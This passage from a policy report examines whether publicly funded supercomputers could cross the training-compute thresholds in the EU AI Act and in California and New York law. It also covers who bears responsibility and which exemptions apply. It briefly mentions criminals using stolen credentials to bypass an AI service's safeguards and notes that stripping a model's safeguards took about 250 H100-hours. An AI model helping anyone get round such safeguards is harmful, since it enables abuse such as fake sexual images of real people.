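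Thieves have also used such accounts to cause harm. Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities. The illegal resellers that Britain's NCSC described in 2026 serve a similar market.

A stolen commercial account gives a criminal immediate access to a closed model that may be several months ahead of anything available to download. On a research cluster, the criminal would have to install an open-weight model and keep it running among other users' jobs. The AI company can watch for misuse and cancel the stolen account, but the criminal can buy another.

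The two kinds of theft can also overlap, since the credentials taken from Fugaku included some for cloud services. A thief interested in AI may find the credentials that researchers leave on a public machine more useful than its chips.

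## Will public clusters pass the training-compute thresholds in AI law?

Several public machines could each pass the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than a month if they trained only one model. Most grants provide far less compute than that, but a few of the largest would be enough. The thresholds in American state laws are ten times higher. None of the grants described so far would reach them, but some planned machines could within two weeks. A publicly funded developer that passes a threshold may still be exempt from the main duties, because several exceptions suit universities and startups.

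### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | Also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
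| EU AI Act, altered models | One-third of the original model's training compute | Whoever altered the model takes on a developer's duties, mostly for the alteration alone |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic facts about the model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as California's |

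The AI Act sets the 10^25 figure, while the 10^23 figure is a rule of thumb from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a model that passes 10^23 but can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10^25 if that model is as capable as the most advanced ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

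*California SB 53* (2025) counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the training-compute total. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. The governor signed the New York changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states can fine only developers above the revenue threshold. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

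The US federal government no longer uses a compute threshold for models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required owners to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

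The White House's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, classifies models by their hacking ability instead of their training compute. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

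### How long would a public machine take?

Dividing a threshold by a machine's daily output gives the time it would need if it did nothing else. At 40% utilization, a chip of the H100's generation performs about 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day. For JUPITER, with about 24,000 of them:

10^25 ÷ (24,000 × 3.5×10^19) ≈ 12 days

| Machine | 10^25 FLOP, whole machine | 10^26 FLOP, whole machine | 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the machine |
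|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 53 days | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 27 days | 9 months | 7 years |
| Frontier, US | 20 days | 6.5 months | 5.5 years |
| Equinox, US (announced for 2026) | 13 days | 4 months | 3.6 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Aurora, US | 5 days | 54 days | 1.5 years |
| Solstice, US (planned), or one EU gigafactory | 31 hours | 13 days | 4 months |

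A tenth of JUPITER would take about four months to reach 10^25 operations, the same time the whole machine would take to reach 10^26. Four months is a normal length for a large training run.

Most projects get less than a tenth of a machine's capacity. The largest ordinary grant on JUPITER provides 0.4% of the machine's yearly capacity, or about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Apertus had a much larger share of Alps, up to 38%, and took about three months to reach 6.3×10^24 FLOP. At that pace, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP after nearly five months.

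Training in an 8-bit number format could roughly halve the table's times for 10^25, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The lower EU threshold is easy to pass. It takes 69,000 H100-hours, which is more than the 50,000-hour NAIRR request described earlier but a twentieth of the largest grant in Britain's open call. Only a few awards or requests are large enough to pass the upper threshold: the largest ALCC request on Aurora, the compute promised to Sarvam AI and the surviving South Korean teams, and possibly the EU's prize for EUROPA.

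These recipients would pass 10^25 only if they used nearly all of their compute on one model, or close to half in the larger cases. The Commission's total excludes compute for exploratory experiments that developers only learn from, but includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away.

A project could also pass the threshold in stages. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as work on the same model, so later training adds to the model's total compute. Apertus 1.5 70B has used about 7.3×10^24 FLOP. Training it on another 6.4 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25, even if the compute came from several grants that were each too small to attract attention.

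### Machines that could pass 10^26

On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, making it about four times as powerful as the largest data centers now running in the EU (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion, but only about €1 billion of the total is committed. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*).

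If the chips are as fast as Nvidia's B200, one gigafactory could perform 2.8×10^27 FLOP in a year. That is enough for 28 training runs of 10^26. If the EU again offered a prize of 2.5% of a year's capacity, but at just one of these sites, the winner would get:

0.025 × (2.8×10^27) = 7×10^25 FLOP

That is at least six times what EUROPA won and seven times the systemic-risk threshold. But private investors are supposed to pay two-thirds of the cost and will presumably want paying customers, so it is uncertain how much time researchers will get. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that AI products from its growing network of data centers will follow EU safety and security standards.

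Europe expects its second "exascale" machine, Alice Recoque, before the gigafactories. The EuroHPC JU says it will arrive in 2027. An exascale machine can perform 10^18 high-precision operations a second.

The largest planned public system in the United States is Solstice at Argonne. The Department of Energy announced it in 2025 as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, so companies may use part of it. If Solstice joined INCITE, the department's worldwide program for researchers, and gave one project 2% of its annual compute, that project would receive about 5.6×10^25 FLOP. A project would need about 3.6% to reach the 10^26 threshold.

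California may also build a public cluster. The law that set the state's threshold calls for a plan for CalCompute, a state-owned cloud platform that would be set up within the University of California if possible. A 14-member consortium must recommend who should be able to use it and deliver the plan by January 1, 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Who is responsible on a state machine?

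Under EU law the main duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be a company, a university or a public authority, even if the model is free. A computing center that only supplies the chips isn't the provider, but a ministry that paid a contractor to train a model and published it under the ministry's name would be the provider.

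The Commission says the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, so Domyn would probably be responsible for EUROPA's model. The duties could also apply to providers outside the EU, such as Sarvam and the Swiss universities that made Apertus, if they supply their models in the EU.

The American state laws apply to a "person" who has trained a frontier model or started training one, which also suggests that they cover the project rather than the center that owns the machine. New York's definition of a person mentions only non-governmental bodies, which seems to exclude a federal laboratory. California doesn't define the word in this part of its law, so it is unclear whether a state university counts.

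Putting responsibility on the developer makes sense for most duties. A university knows what data it used and can test its own model, while the computing center may know nothing about either. Security is harder because, above 10^25 FLOP, an EU provider must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A university that trains on JUPITER can secure its own accounts, but it can't fix the machine's network or decide when staff install updates. The break-in at Fugaku came through a status page that none of the machine's users controlled. Unless the grant agreement assigns these security tasks to the operator, the legally responsible party may be unable to do them.

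Public grants make it easier to estimate and report training compute in advance. Developers should estimate their compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Applicants for public compute already tell the funder how many GPU-hours they want, so EuroHPC could flag a project likely to pass the threshold before training starts. A private developer can keep its plans private until it has to notify the Commission.

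### Who could pass a threshold and escape the duties?

California and New York use revenue to separate large companies from small ones. At the November rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $200 million in chip time, so a developer that can afford one will often have a lot of revenue or very rich investors. But with a subsidy equal to a tenth of the money in South Korea's planned frontier program, a startup with no customers could pass 10^26 FLOP. California would require that startup only to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, and couldn't fine it for failing to do either.

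A rich university might face stricter rules than the startup. Many large universities take in far more than $500 million a year, and California's law has no exemption for academic research. New York's law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited universities in the state while they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium of New York universities, whether or not the work is research. A university in Michigan is not exempt if its model operates in New York.

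EU law has no general exemption for universities, but it leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market. A laboratory could therefore avoid these duties if it trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP, studied it and never released it. Publishing the weights usually counts as putting a model on the market, but the Act also requires a "commercial activity", which can include giving something away. A university that publishes a model purely for other researchers might argue that this isn't commercial. The Commission decides such questions case by case, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

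The EU's open-source exception removes only some duties, and only for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Developers who publish such a model under a suitable license don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The license can't ban commercial use, so Japan's PLaMo-100B wouldn't qualify. EUROPA has to publish its model's weights, but it must still test the model and reduce serious risks if the model passes the threshold.

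A developer above 10^25 can also argue to the Commission that its model isn't among the most advanced. A public project with results like those of Apertus would have a strong case. But the Commission says the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" rises as companies release better models. A public model that is dangerous by 2026 standards could therefore count as ordinary in 2028. Heim and Anderljung's proposed NAIRR tiers had the same weakness.

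Scientific models are a bigger gap. The EU rules cover general-purpose models, and the Commission says a weather or physics model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside them. A specialized protein or DNA model probably would too, however much compute it used. American state laws also cover only models designed for general use. The University of Chicago's INCITE grant for protein design provides roughly 10^24 FLOP or more, depending on the machine. If the team spent it all on one model trained mainly on protein sequences, that model would exceed Biden's biological threshold about tenfold, but no compute threshold in the current EU or state laws would apply to it.

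### Do the thresholds still mark danger?

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while the far more capable Kimi K2.5 is below it. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California counts compute the way Anthropic does, those models wouldn't be frontier models under SB 53.

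Better methods keep widening this gap. Suppose a model needed 10^25 FLOP to train when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If efficiency has since improved three- to sixfold a year, an equally capable model would now need 1.5×10^23 to 7.7×10^23 FLOP, or 100,000 to 540,000 H100-hours. That would fit easily within a EuroHPC Large Scale grant.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, lets developers keep even more compute out of the count. The EU total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models but that lawmakers removed them from the final version.

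The one-third rule for altered models also has little to do with misuse. For Kimi K2.5, a third of the original compute is 1.9×10^24 FLOP, or about 1.3 million H100-hours. Removing the model's safeguards took at most 250 H100-hours, less than one five-thousandth of that threshold. The Commission chose one-third because it expects alterations of that size to change a model significantly, and it admits that few current projects are likely to qualify.

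Despite these problems, legislators have good reasons to keep the thresholds. The main one is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it has a model to test, so regulators can learn about a large project months before release. The Commission calls compute an imperfect measure but the most suitable one at present, and asks only for an estimate accurate to within 30%. A test of hacking ability like the one in the June 2026 order measures danger more directly, but it requires a working model and does not measure biological dangers.

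The thresholds also exempt the people who need public compute most. Students in the NAIRR class each get less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute needed to reach even the lower EU threshold, so they don't have to work out whether their coursework counts as a general-purpose model. Lowering the 10^25 FLOP threshold enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also cover Apertus, a much weaker model. A threshold low enough to cover someone removing a model's safeguards would apply to almost every researcher with a grant.

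The laws allow for changes. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter. The state's legislators also wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might someday pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.
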